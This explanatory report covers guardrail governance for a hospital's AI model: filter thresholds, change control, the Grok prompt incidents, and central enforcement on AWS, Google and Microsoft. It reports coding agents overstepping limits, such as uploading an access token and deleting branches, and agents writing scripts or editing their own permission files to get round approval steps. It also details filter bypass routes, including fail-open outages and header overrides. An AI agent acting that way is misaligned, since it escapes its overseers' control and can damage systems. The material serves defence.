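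Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. But their own copy of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one. The final design therefore accounts for little of the fall in refusals since 2025.

The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which matters in a hospital. It depends on the internal numbers of one model, so Larkmoor could not keep the same probe after changing the model. The filter row in the baseline therefore names a model release.

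### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a service much larger than Larkmoor's handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The team can run its filter at two threshold settings. Setting A catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate ones, while setting B catches 85% and wrongly blocks 0.05%. These figures are invented.

| Per day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
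| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 85 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 15 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 14.5% |

Even under setting B, which blocks more accurately, about six out of seven blocked users have done nothing wrong, because harmful requests are so rare. A high number of complaints therefore doesn't prove that the filter is faulty.

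Setting A stops ten more harmful requests a day than setting B but wrongly blocks about 4,500 more legitimate ones, or about 450 for each extra harmful request stopped. The team has to decide whether one harmful answer is worse than 450 wrongful refusals. It surely is if the answer gives detailed help with a biological weapon, but not if it is a crude joke, so the team might reasonably choose A for weapons and B for crude humour. The decision is harder for self-harm requests in a hospital, where a wrongful block could delay the treatment of an overdose.

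Wrongful blocks also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. Suppose toxicologists and pharmacists send 20,000 of the million requests and receive half of the wrongful blocks. One in eight of their requests would be wrongly blocked under A, and one in eighty under B. Specialists who are blocked as often as under A will probably stop using the assistant or find a way around the filter.

The number of harmful requests is usually the least certain figure, because the team can count only the ones it has found. If there were 10 a day instead of 100, A would stop one more harmful request than B but still block 4,500 more legitimate ones. Catch rates are also uncertain. If a filter catches 95 of 100 test prompts, its true rate on prompts of that kind could be between about 89% and 98%, and determined attackers will get past it more often than the test prompts did.

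The team could also use A to flag requests and a slower, more accurate classifier to decide which of those to block. If the second classifier kept 98% of the correct flags and cleared 90% of the wrong ones, the service would miss about 7 harmful requests a day and wrongly block about 500. That is fewer missed requests than with B, for the same number of wrongful blocks, and the slower classifier would run on only about 0.5% of requests. Using people for the second check would be impractical, because reviewing 5,095 flags at one minute each would take 85 hours a day.

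### A change from proposal to rollback

The poisons unit at Larkmoor now asks for a looser self-harm threshold, so that the filter blocks only high-severity messages. Last month the filter blocked 60 of the unit's 800 questions, and a toxicologist judged 57 of the 60 to be legitimate.

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is useful for organising such a change and applies to any kind of information system. Its control CM-3 covers configuration changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces the control, which requires an organisation to decide which kinds of change it will control, review each proposal with security and privacy in mind, and record the decision. The organisation must then carry out the approved change, keep the records and monitor the activity. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* includes CM-3 in two of the baselines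 that the US government uses to assess cloud services.

The other standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is specific to AI. ETSI, a European standards body, published it in December 2025 as EN 304 223, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Under it, any organisation that creates or adapts an AI system is a developer, and any that deploys one is a system operator. Larkmoor is both, because it builds its own assistant. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

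Each change starts with a proposal that gives the present and proposed values, the reason, the people affected, the possible harm and how to reverse the change. ETSI requires developers and operators to address the security risks whenever they add or update a setting, so even a change to one threshold needs a short risk review.

A second person then reviews the proposal. CM-3 requires review and approval but doesn't explicitly require the reviewer to be someone other than the proposer. NIST's discussion of the control, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, mentions change boards as one way to review and approve changes. Larkmoor should require a different reviewer, and its release software should reject any version that lacks an approval from a second account. The reviewer should compare the complete text of versions 14 and 15, because a proposal to change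 one threshold may also include an unrelated edit to the instructions.

The team then runs regression tests, which check whether the change has broken something that worked before. It sets the pass marks in advance so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. In this invented case, version 14 blocks 75 of 1,000 legitimate questions about overdoses and version 15 blocks 9. Of 300 requests the filter should stop, version 14 stops 282 and version 15 stops 264. The reviewer might accept the 18 additional misses for the poisons unit, a specialist unit with named staff, but not for the other wards. The approval would then cover only the poisons unit.

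Testers should also switch off the filter to see whether the assistant withholds its answer, as the baseline requires. ETSI requires operators to test a system before deployment and to rerun evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version, with new security testing.

Larkmoor can release the change in stages. For the first week, version 15 scores the unit's real questions but version 14 still does the blocking. This is called a shadow deployment, and Cunningham and colleagues used one for a month to measure their final refusal rate. Version 15 then takes over at one hospital, and later at the rest. These stages will reveal wrongful blocks and software faults, but probably not harmful requests that version 15 misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a trial with 2,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none,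 so Larkmoor has to measure the catch rate with the regression tests.

Rollback means restoring version 14 as a complete set. The team decides beforehand what will trigger it, such as any reply that reaches a user without a filter score. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. Larkmoor should practise rolling back, which may reveal that someone has deleted the old filter or that a supplier has withdrawn it.

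A new jailbreak may not leave time for a week of shadow testing. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, while a deeper redesign takes weeks to months. Anthropic's account of its May 2025 protections describes one method, in which a language model writes many variations of the new attack and the company trains a classifier on them. Larkmoor needs a faster way to test and approve urgent fixes, perhaps with two people on call, a short set of tests and a full review the next day. The short set should still include legitimate questions, because a hasty fix can block those questions for an entire ward.

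### What the standards require for prompts and settings

ETSI recommends but does not require that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts (also called system instructions) and to other settings that affect how the system works. Sharing the log with operators and users is optional. A separate provision does require developers to create an audit trail covering the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts. It would be hard to meet that requirement without recording prompt changes, but a developer could argue about how much detail it needs. Larkmoor should record every change.

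NIST is adapting its controls for AI through what it calls overlays, but these are far from finished. NIST (2026) circulated an outline in January that covers only predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. The outline would extend the configuration baseline (control CM-2) to AI software, data pipelines and model settings. Under CM-4, NIST also warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The outline lists CM-3, which covers change control, as a candidate but gives no AI-specific guidance for it.

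NIST planned to issue drafts of the first two volumes for public comment by the third quarter of its 2026 financial year (April to June). On 20 October 2026 the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. The only recent news there was that the project had been renamed, after an executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". A hospital assistant built on a language model falls under the planned volume on generative AI. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until then, Larkmoor has to apply the general controls itself.

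### The changes to Grok's system prompt

xAI, founded by Elon Musk, twice blamed unauthorised changes for the behaviour of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, Grok briefly avoided unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. According to the press report *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, engineering lead Igor Babuschkin said a rogue employee had told Grok to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation. He said xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

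In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company admitted that this person had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. An employee could therefore release a prompt without review. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that normal answers returned after a few hours and that xAI did not explain how the person had obtained such access or why nobody noticed at first.

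The unauthorised change may also have affected Grok's answers on other topics. When a user later asked how many Jews Hitler had killed, Grok expressed scepticism about the accepted figure of six million. xAI attributed this answer to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* explained, publication would let the public comment on each alteration. The company did not specify the new checks.

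There is some evidence that xAI kept its promise to publish. In July 2025, after Grok gave more embarrassing answers, xAI changed the prompts again and posted the details on GitHub, and Willison (2025) linked to the published edit. xAI said at the same time that it was actively monitoring Grok. It is much harder for an outsider to establish whether one employee can still change the live prompt alone, because a published file doesn't prove that a second person approved it or that the running service uses it.

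The July faults also had a different cause. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the internet and picked up a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. A second reviewer could have read the prompt carefully and approved it without foreseeing either result. Regression tests that put simple questions to the complete system, with its search tool switched on, would have been more likely to catch these faults.

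## Making the approved configuration apply to every model call

Suppose Larkmoor has approved version 14 for its wards and version 15 for the poisons unit, and twelve of its applications call models. They include the ward assistant, a tool that drafts letters and a nightly job that summarises discharge notes. If each team adds the guardrail to its own requests, it must do so everywhere its code calls a model. A developer might copy sample code that leaves the guardrail out, or write a retry routine that switches to a backup model without it. Someone might remove it while debugging and forget to put it back.

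A call without a guardrail returns an ordinary answer, so nobody is likely to notice that the guardrail is missing. If twelve teams each have a 95% chance of applying the guardrail to all their calls, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all twelve succeed is 0.95^12, or about 54%.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) added a partial remedy to Bedrock, its service for running models from many developers. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced access rules that name a required guardrail. Bedrock rejects any call that doesn't use that guardrail, so a team that forgets it will see an error the first time it runs the code. But every team still has to add the guardrail, and the rule restricts only the accounts and roles that an administrator has applied it to.

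With central enforcement, an administrator chooses the guardrail once and the platform applies it to every call. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer some form of this, but they differ in what happens when a team chooses a different one.

### Amazon Bedrock

Automatic enforcement of Amazon Bedrock guardrails across accounts became generally available on 3 April 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). An AWS organisation is a set of accounts under one management account, and Larkmoor might give each application its own account. The security team creates a guardrail in the management account and attaches a policy that applies it to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. An account's administrator can enforce a second guardrail in that account, and an application can name a third in its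 request. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains that all three then run, and that the strictest setting applies if they contain the same control.

An application team can therefore add protection but can't remove any, which also makes exceptions harder. If the organisation's guardrail blocks questions about overdoses, no setting in the poisons unit's own account will let them through. The security team would have to attach a different policy to that account, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* recommends for teams with different needs. AWS merges policies from different levels of the organisation into one effective policy for each account, so the security team should check the effective policy.

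AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* requires the policy to name a numbered version of the guardrail, not the working draft. A numbered version never changes, so nobody can loosen the filter while the policy still names the version Larkmoor tested. The security team edits the number in the policy to release a new version and restores the old number to roll back.

Enforcement is separate for each AWS region, which is a geographic group of data centres, so the guardrail must exist in every region where Larkmoor wants it to apply. If the security team sets it up only in London and Frankfurt, a developer's call to a model in Ireland will run without the hospital's guardrail. Larkmoor should forbid model calls in any region where it hasn't set up the guardrail.

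Some models don't support guardrails. In January 2026, when enforcement was in preview, AWS warned that calls to these models would produce an error. Larkmoor's protocol search might rely on one of them, an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare passages. If so, the search would have stopped working as soon as enforcement began. Administrators can now list models to include or exclude, and AWS's sample policy excludes two embedding models. Including all models and excluding a few is safer, because a list of the models in use today would miss one that a team adopts next month.

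AWS blocks the deletion of a guardrail while an enforcement setting refers to it, but someone with enough access could remove the setting first. *aws-prevention v5.4.0* (2026), a release note from the cloud governance software vendor Turbot, describes a check for organisation-wide rules that deny calls to change or delete account-level enforcement.

AWS warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier in the policy makes all Bedrock calls across the target accounts fail. Its launch post also lists "non-enforcement of safeguards" as a possible result. Larkmoor should attach a new policy to one test account first, then confirm that ordinary calls work and that the guardrail blocks a test prompt.

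Applications can also mark the parts of an input that they want a guardrail to check, which saves money when much of the input is standard text. But if an enforced guardrail follows those marks, a team can mark one harmless sentence and leave the rest unchecked. AWS's preview guide advised administrators to set the relevant option, `input_tags`, to "ignore", but the sample policy beside that advice set it to "honor".

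AWS has since deprecated that option, according to its *AccountEnforcedGuardrailOutputConfiguration*. The replacement has two values, which administrators can set separately for system instructions and for the conversation. "Comprehensive", the default, checks everything regardless of marks, and "selective" checks only the marked parts. If an application marks nothing, selective checking still covers the whole conversation but skips the system instructions.

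AWS's current sample policy uses "selective" for system instructions. If Larkmoor copied it unchanged, the guardrail would skip any unmarked system instructions. This would matter most if the application team put retrieved documents in the system instructions, because the guardrail could then miss hostile instructions in a referral letter.

Bedrock has a second network address, which accepts requests in formats designed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AWS's *Monitor the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. AWS's instructions for testing enforcement list four calls, none of them in those formats. Larkmoor should test the second address with a prompt that the guardrail ought to block before letting an application use that address.

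### Google Model Armor

Model Armor is Google's service for filtering prompts and replies. Administrators can set minimum requirements, called floor settings, for an organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. Google refuses any new or edited template (a saved set of filter settings) that is less strict than the floor. A project can also use its floor settings to screen live calls to Gemini, Google's family of models.

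If floor settings conflict, the lower level overrides the higher one. In an example from Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, a folder requires a filter for malicious links, and a project inside it requires jailbreak detection instead. Only the project's requirement applies to templates in that project. A project can also select "Disable", which removes everything it inherits.

If any project can remove the floor, the floor is only a default. Larkmoor could make it a real minimum by controlling who can edit floor settings in each project. Google has a dedicated role for editing them, but other roles can include the same permission, so the security team would have to check those too.

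Screening of live calls, when turned on from the command line, also starts in a weak mode called "inspect only", which detects violations but lets them through. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* gives a separate command for blocking them. The screening covers only one method of calling Gemini, `generateContent`, and doesn't cover uploaded files such as PDFs. Larkmoor's application would itself have to send a scanned referral letter to Model Armor.

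A template named in a request overrides the project's floor for that call and makes the platform ignore its built-in safety filters. Google limits the damage by comparing templates with the floor, but only when someone creates or edits them. A lax template older than the floor may therefore still work, so Larkmoor should look for such templates whenever it raises a floor.

### Microsoft Foundry

In Foundry, a new guardrail has no effect until someone assigns it to a model deployment or an agent. A new deployment otherwise uses Microsoft's default, which gives Larkmoor some protection but not the settings it approved. The only agents that guardrails cover are those built in Microsoft's Agent Service, so an agent that Larkmoor built elsewhere and only registered in Foundry would need other protection.

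An application can override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming another one in a header, a line of settings sent with the request. If the poisons unit's looser guardrail sits in the same Azure resource as the wards' guardrail, a ward application could name the looser one in its header, and the deployment's settings page would still show the approved one. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the main filters off, but not to loosen them.

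Microsoft's *Configure content filters* says that customers create filters within a resource, so Larkmoor could keep the poisons unit in a separate resource. Larkmoor could also route requests through a server that removes the header.

Microsoft's guardrail policies, which set minimum controls for a subscription or part of one, detect violations only after they occur. A new policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear, and results arrive only after a scan. Microsoft tells administrators to then open each failing deployment and correct its guardrail. Nothing in these instructions suggests that the deployment stops answering in the meantime.

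Azure can prevent some other mistakes. Turbot (2026) describes a built-in policy that restricts deployments to approved models. When the policy's effect is set to "Deny", Azure rejects an unlisted model before creating the deployment. Larkmoor could therefore block an unapproved model at once, but an incorrectly filtered deployment might answer questions until someone read the scan results.

### One conflict under three sets of rules

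Suppose Larkmoor's security team requires filter A, which detects jailbreaks, for the whole hospital group. The poisons unit sets only filter B, which detects personal data. The table assumes that the Google project screens live calls and blocks violations.

| What the unit does | Bedrock | Model Armor | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets only B for its own account, project or deployment | A and B run | Only B runs | B and Microsoft's four standard harm filters run; a scan later reports that A is missing |
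| Keeps A, but names a guardrail with only B in one request | A and B run | Only B runs if an old template allows it; Google refuses to create a new one | B and the four harm filters run for that call |
| Tries to remove the central setting | A still runs | No Model Armor filter runs | The deployment returns to Microsoft's default guardrail |

Bedrock's rule suits a hospital group that wants a guaranteed minimum, although every exception has to go through the central team. Google's rule lets a specialist unit adjust its own filters quickly, but a careless project team can also remove a protection that the whole group depends on. Permissions can narrow this difference, because Google's floor holds if Larkmoor's project staff cannot edit floor settings, and Bedrock's minimum is easy to lower if too many people can edit policies in the AWS management account.

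### When the filter itself fails

Central enforcement doesn't help if the filter stops working and the platform sends requests through anyway. Microsoft's filter failed open in October 2024 and still did in April 2026, according to the company's *Content filtering overview*. An unfiltered request returns status code 200, which normally means success, so the application has to check the returned data for the error message.

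The field containing the error has also changed from `content_filter_result` in Microsoft's 2024 example to `content_filter_results` in the newer one. If Larkmoor's developers wrote their check from the old example, it might never find the error.

Google's integration also fails open. It skips screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region. In blocking mode, however, Google reports permission and quota problems as errors, and a request fails if the template it specifies doesn't exist in that region.

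Azure similarly rejects a request that names a guardrail that doesn't exist. Mohanty (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, described how a user got past an "invalid content filter policy" error by replacing the filter. Azure doesn't stop traffic during a filter outage, though an administrator who had seen that error might assume it does. AWS's enforcement guide doesn't discuss an outage of the guardrail service, so Larkmoor should ask AWS what would happen.

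In an invented example, the ward assistant receives 2,400 requests an hour and its filter is down for 45 minutes. Of the 1,800 requests in that time, the filter should have stopped nine, and the model refuses six of those because of its training. Another 36 are legitimate questions that need an answer within minutes.

| During the outage | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests answered | 1,791 | 0 |
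| Urgent questions left unanswered | 0 | 36 |
| Harmful requests answered | 3 | 0 |

If the written protocol that Larkmoor's baseline links to answers 30 of the 36 urgent questions, failing closed means six people have to phone a colleague. A hospital could reasonably accept that to avoid three harmful answers, especially if one might contain a dangerous dose. A service with no written protocol might choose differently.

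The estimate of three harmful answers assumes ordinary traffic. An attacker who knows that the filter fails open can wait for an outage, or try to cause one by flooding the filter with long requests, and then send hundreds of harmful prompts. If the filter failed closed, the same flood would stop the assistant but release no harmful answers. This is a stronger reason to fail closed in a public chatbot than in an assistant that only hospital staff can reach.

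When the main filter is down, Larkmoor could block requests that use patient records but allow plain searches of its own protocols. It could also keep a simple backup filter, such as a list of forbidden phrases, on its own server. The backup would catch fewer harmful requests than the main filter, but most staff would still get answers during an outage.

Larkmoor also has to decide how long to wait for a slow filter. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway (a server that passes requests on to a model) that sends text to AWS's filters. By default, the gateway waits five seconds and then rejects the request. Administrators can make it fail open instead, which lets the request through unchecked. MuleSoft's high-availability example does this and cuts the wait to three seconds. If 0.2% of checks normally took longer than that, a service with 20,000 requests a day would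 let about 40 through unchecked on a day with no outage. WSO2, another gateway supplier, calls the same option "Passthrough on Error" and turns it off in its example.

### Showing a reply before the check has finished

Streaming a reply as the model writes it can let part of a harmful answer through even when the output filter is working. Without streaming, Microsoft usually withholds the whole of a blocked reply, although part of a long one occasionally gets through.

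MuleSoft's gateway doesn't check streamed replies, even if the administrator has turned on reply checking. A developer who enables streaming to make the assistant feel faster could remove the output filter without knowing it. Larkmoor's tests should include a streamed reply that the filter ought to block.

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and a reply is 400 tokens long. If the application checks the whole reply before showing any of it, the nurse waits a little over eight seconds. If it checks and releases 50 tokens at a time, she starts reading after just over one second, but she will already have received 300 tokens if the reply becomes recognisably dangerous only at token 320. The application can then clear her screen, but she may have read most of that text.

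Nearly all of that wait is the time the model takes to generate text. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds only about 50 to 100 milliseconds, so a faster filter would barely shorten the wait. Larger segments give the filter more context but delay the first words.

Streaming also makes it harder to fail closed. If the application has already shown the text when it detects that the filter didn't run, it can't withhold the answer as Larkmoor's baseline requires. It would have to hold each segment until it had confirmed that the filter had checked it. For the ward assistant, Larkmoor might stream draft letters but hold back answers about doses until the whole reply has passed. The software should also wait for a complete check before it carries out any tool call, because it may not be able to undo the action.

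### Models on the operator's own servers

If Larkmoor runs an open model itself, it has to build the enforcement that a cloud platform would otherwise provide. AWS lets customers use Bedrock's guardrails with models that run elsewhere, but the customer's software has to request each check. Using them would also mean sending patients' text to AWS. Keeping that text in-house was a main reason for Larkmoor to run its own model, so it would probably prefer filters on its own machines.

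The usual approach is to send every request through a gateway. The gateway identifies the application from its credentials and looks up its approved baseline. It discards any model name, temperature or guardrail setting that the application isn't allowed to choose, and adds the approved values. It then runs the input filter, sends the request to the model, runs the output filter and records the baseline version with the result. A ward application can't obtain the poisons unit's thresholds, because the gateway sets thresholds based on the application's identity.

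A bought gateway also needs careful setup. MuleSoft's gateway uses the draft version of a guardrail unless the administrator enters a version number, so someone could change the guardrail without a new approval. It also has separate switches for checking requests and replies, and an administrator could easily turn on only one.

AWS announced its own Bedrock Gateway at its 2026 conference. According to ITPro's *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (2026), administrators can decide which models each user or group may call. AWS presented the product mainly as a way to control spending, but a hospital could use the same restriction to stop staff from calling untested models. The product can also choose a model automatically for each request, so Larkmoor would have to limit that choice to models it had tested with its filters.

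A gateway covers every model call only if applications cannot reach the model any other way. Software that serves models usually listens for requests on a network port, and anyone who can connect to that port may be able to skip the filters. Larkmoor should configure its network so that only the gateway can connect, and require a digital certificate that only the gateway holds. On a cloud platform, it would remove the applications' permission to call models and grant it only to the gateway.

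The security team should then try to get around the gateway, for example by sending requests directly to the model server from a ward computer, an application server and the development network. All of these requests should fail. Someone logged in to the model server may still be able to call the model from there, so very few people should have that access.

Sending every model call through a gateway also makes the assistant less reliable. Suppose the gateway and the model server each work 99.9% of the time, the filter works 99.5% of the time, and their failures are independent. If Larkmoor fails closed, the assistant is available about 99.3% of the time, which means about 61 hours of downtime a year. The model server alone would be down for about nine hours. Adding a second copy of the filter would reduce the total to about 18 hours if the two copies failed independently. In practice the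 total would be somewhat higher, because two copies of the same software can fail for the same reason.

Larkmoor also needs to control what runs behind the gateway. An admission check compares each model server with the baseline before the server may answer requests. A separate program hashes each weight file, checks the serving software and start-up settings, and confirms that the server accepts connections only from the gateway. It also sends a test prompt through the gateway to confirm that the filter blocks it. If every check passes, the program adds the server to the gateway's list, and the gateway sends requests only to servers on that list.

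Suppose a machine is short of memory and an engineer starts the 4-bit copy of the model instead of the approved 8-bit copy. That copy's hash doesn't match version 14, so the server never joins the list and no ward receives its answers. The program should tell the engineer which item failed, because an unexplained rejection gives people a reason to look for a way around the check.

The checking program can also break, but failing closed disrupts less here than it does for a filter, because servers already on the list can keep working and only new or restarted ones have to wait. This would be a problem for Larkmoor mainly if many servers restarted at once, for example after a power cut, so it should keep a second copy of the program on another machine.

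A start-up check also doesn't update servers that are already running. If Larkmoor replaces version 14 because of a newly discovered jailbreak, a server that passed the old check could keep using the old settings for weeks. The release process therefore has to remove every server from the list and readmit it under the new baseline, doing a few at a time so that the wards still have an assistant.

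## Locking the permission settings of AI agents

Larkmoor's gateway checks the text going into and out of a model, but a command that does serious damage can look harmless as text. Suppose a developer on the application team asks a coding agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of the assistant's code. The agent proposes one short line that deletes branches on the shared server, and a filter for violence or self-harm would not flag it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions a similar deletion at the company, as well as incidents in which Claude uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to modify a production database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

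In a coding agent, the model writes a command, software on the developer's laptop runs it, and the model uses the output to write the next command. The operator can set limits in that software. An approval prompt pauses the agent until the developer accepts or rejects a command. Permission rules allow or deny in advance every command that matches a pattern. They are easy to write, but a pattern may match only a command's wording. If Larkmoor denies `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, the agent could still write a short script that deletes the same files.

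A sandbox covers that script too, because it limits what a command can reach, regardless of how the agent words it. The operating system runs the command with reduced permissions, and any program the command starts has the same limits. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the defaults for Codex, the company's coding agent. Commands can change files in the project folder but have no network access. They can still read most files on the laptop, because compilers and similar tools need files outside that folder. Blocking the network stops a command from uploading a password it finds, but whatever the agent reads still goes to the model as part of the conversation. Larkmoor's developers should therefore keep patient records off these laptops.

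### Managed settings in Claude Code

Developers who use Claude Code can write permission rules in their own settings files, and a project can include shared rules. An administrator's managed settings override both, as Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains. Administrators can put these settings in `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` on Linux, or in the equivalent system folders on macOS and Windows. They can also deliver them through device-management software or Anthropic's web console.

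Anthropic's sample file denies access to two groups of files that often hold passwords and keys. It also sets `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to "disable", which turns off the mode that skips approval prompts. The `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` setting makes Claude Code ignore permission rules that developers write themselves. Without it, a developer could still allow commands that the managed file doesn't cover.

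Larkmoor could unintentionally override this policy by adding another. If several managed policies reach the same laptop, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked one and ignores nearly everything in the others. A policy set in the web console ranks above one sent through device management, which ranks above one in the file. If the security team has put its rules in the file on every laptop and a colleague later uses the console to set a default model, the laptops follow the console's policy, which contains none of those rules, and Claude Code gives no warning. Since version 2.1.242, an administrator can choose to merge the policies instead, and the `/status` command lists any that Claude Code skipped.

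The console's policy also doesn't reach developers who use Claude through Bedrock or Foundry, or whose requests go through an ordinary gateway like Larkmoor's. The hospital should therefore put the policy on the laptops.

A typing error can remove protections as well. If the file isn't valid JSON (the format it uses), perhaps because of a missing comma, Claude Code ignores all its settings. A few settings fail closed when their values are invalid. An invalid list of permitted models, for example, leaves only the default model available. Anthropic doesn't list the setting that forbids bypass mode among these, so a misspelt value might leave the mode available. It makes sense to try the file on one laptop before sending it to all of them.

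Even under a valid policy, developers can switch models for a session unless the administrator restricts the choice. Anyone with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the managed file. The policy also applies only to Claude Code, so it doesn't restrict other agents that a developer installs.

### Requirements and defaults in Codex

For Codex, OpenAI separates requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. In June 2026, *Managed configuration* listed three places for requirements: OpenAI's cloud service, macOS device management and a system file, which is `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` on Linux and macOS. Codex combines the three setting by setting, with the cloud service taking the highest priority and the file the lowest, so a colleague who used the cloud service to change one setting would leave Larkmoor's other requirements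 in force.

An administrator can forbid unsupervised use by leaving "never", the setting that turns off prompts, out of the list of permitted approval policies. The list of permitted sandbox modes should also omit `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox. OpenAI's June sample omits both but still permits the "untrusted" approval policy. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), on Daniel Vaughan's blog, lists that policy as removed in version 0.149.0, so Larkmoor should check copied settings against the version it runs.

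Codex fetches the cloud requirements on a "best-effort basis". If a laptop has no valid saved copy and can't reach the service, Codex runs without the requirements. Larkmoor can guard against this by putting the same restrictions in the system file.

Codex can also apply looser sandbox rules to machines whose names match a pattern, such as a group of test servers. OpenAI warns administrators not to treat a machine's name as proof of its identity. A developer who could rename a laptop might get the test servers' rules. On Windows, the managed defaults file is in the user's profile, so Larkmoor should use it only for preferences.

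### One denied command

Suppose an agent is trying to find out why the ward assistant's letters have the wrong margins. It proposes using `curl`, a program that transfers data over the internet, to send a log file to an outside debugging site. The developer's personal rule allows `curl` because she uses it for testing, but Larkmoor's managed policy denies it.

In Claude Code, the managed denial applies regardless of her own settings. If Larkmoor has also turned on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, the software ignores her rule. She gets no prompt to accept out of habit, and the policy blocks her from restarting in bypass mode. In Codex, a managed rule can require a prompt or forbid a command, but it can't allow one. Codex applies the stricter of the managed rule and her own, so the command still doesn't run.

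The agent might then write a Python script that sends the same log file. A rule about `curl` may not match the script, in which case the sandbox settings determine whether the script can send the file. Claude Code's sandbox can restrict commands to a list of approved sites, and a managed setting can stop developers from adding to that list. Codex's sandbox blocks the network by default, so the agent would have to ask to run the script outside the sandbox. Larkmoor needs both the command rule and the network limit.

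### Agents that can edit their own settings

An agent normally runs under the developer's account and can change whatever that account can change, which may include the settings file that sets which commands need approval. If the agent adds a rule allowing all Python scripts, they run without a prompt in that session and later ones. If the file is part of the project, the new rule may also apply to colleagues who download the latest code.

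An agent doesn't need a hostile aim to bypass its permission settings. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) points out that training an agent to finish tasks creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle. An attacker could also plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads.

Both vendors try to prevent an agent from editing its own permission settings. Codex makes its settings folder inside the project read-only, and the operating system enforces this on sandboxed commands. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions instead of the developer, and its default rules include blocking changes to the agent's own permissions. A file restriction is more dependable here because a classifier can misjudge a request.

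Anthropic has acknowledged that very broad allow rules would let commands skip auto mode's classifier, and auto mode now ignores such rules while it is on. Anthropic says its list of these rules is inevitably incomplete. OpenAI warns of a gap in the sandbox too, since an agent could alter project code that another program later runs outside it.

The permission settings should belong to an account that the agent cannot use. On a Linux laptop, the administrator account would own the managed settings file, and the developer's account could read it but not change it. The developer would also need to work without administrator rights, because the agent might otherwise be able to use them. Device-management software can restore an altered file on a schedule, but Claude Code reloads the file whenever it changes, so an altered policy could apply for almost a day if the software runs daily.

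The same rule applies to anything the settings depend on. Codex can run a managed script to check each command before it executes, but administrators have to deliver the script themselves. If they put it in a folder the agent can write to, the agent could change the check without touching the settings. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, only people with an owner role can edit policies in its web console. Larkmoor should make sure that no agent runs with an owner's login, or with credentials that could change the guardrails in Larkmoor's cloud account.

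### Approval fatigue

A locked policy may still depend on prompts that people have stopped reading. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look harder at a plan than at a single command.

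Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Rejections fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give this breakdown:

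| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

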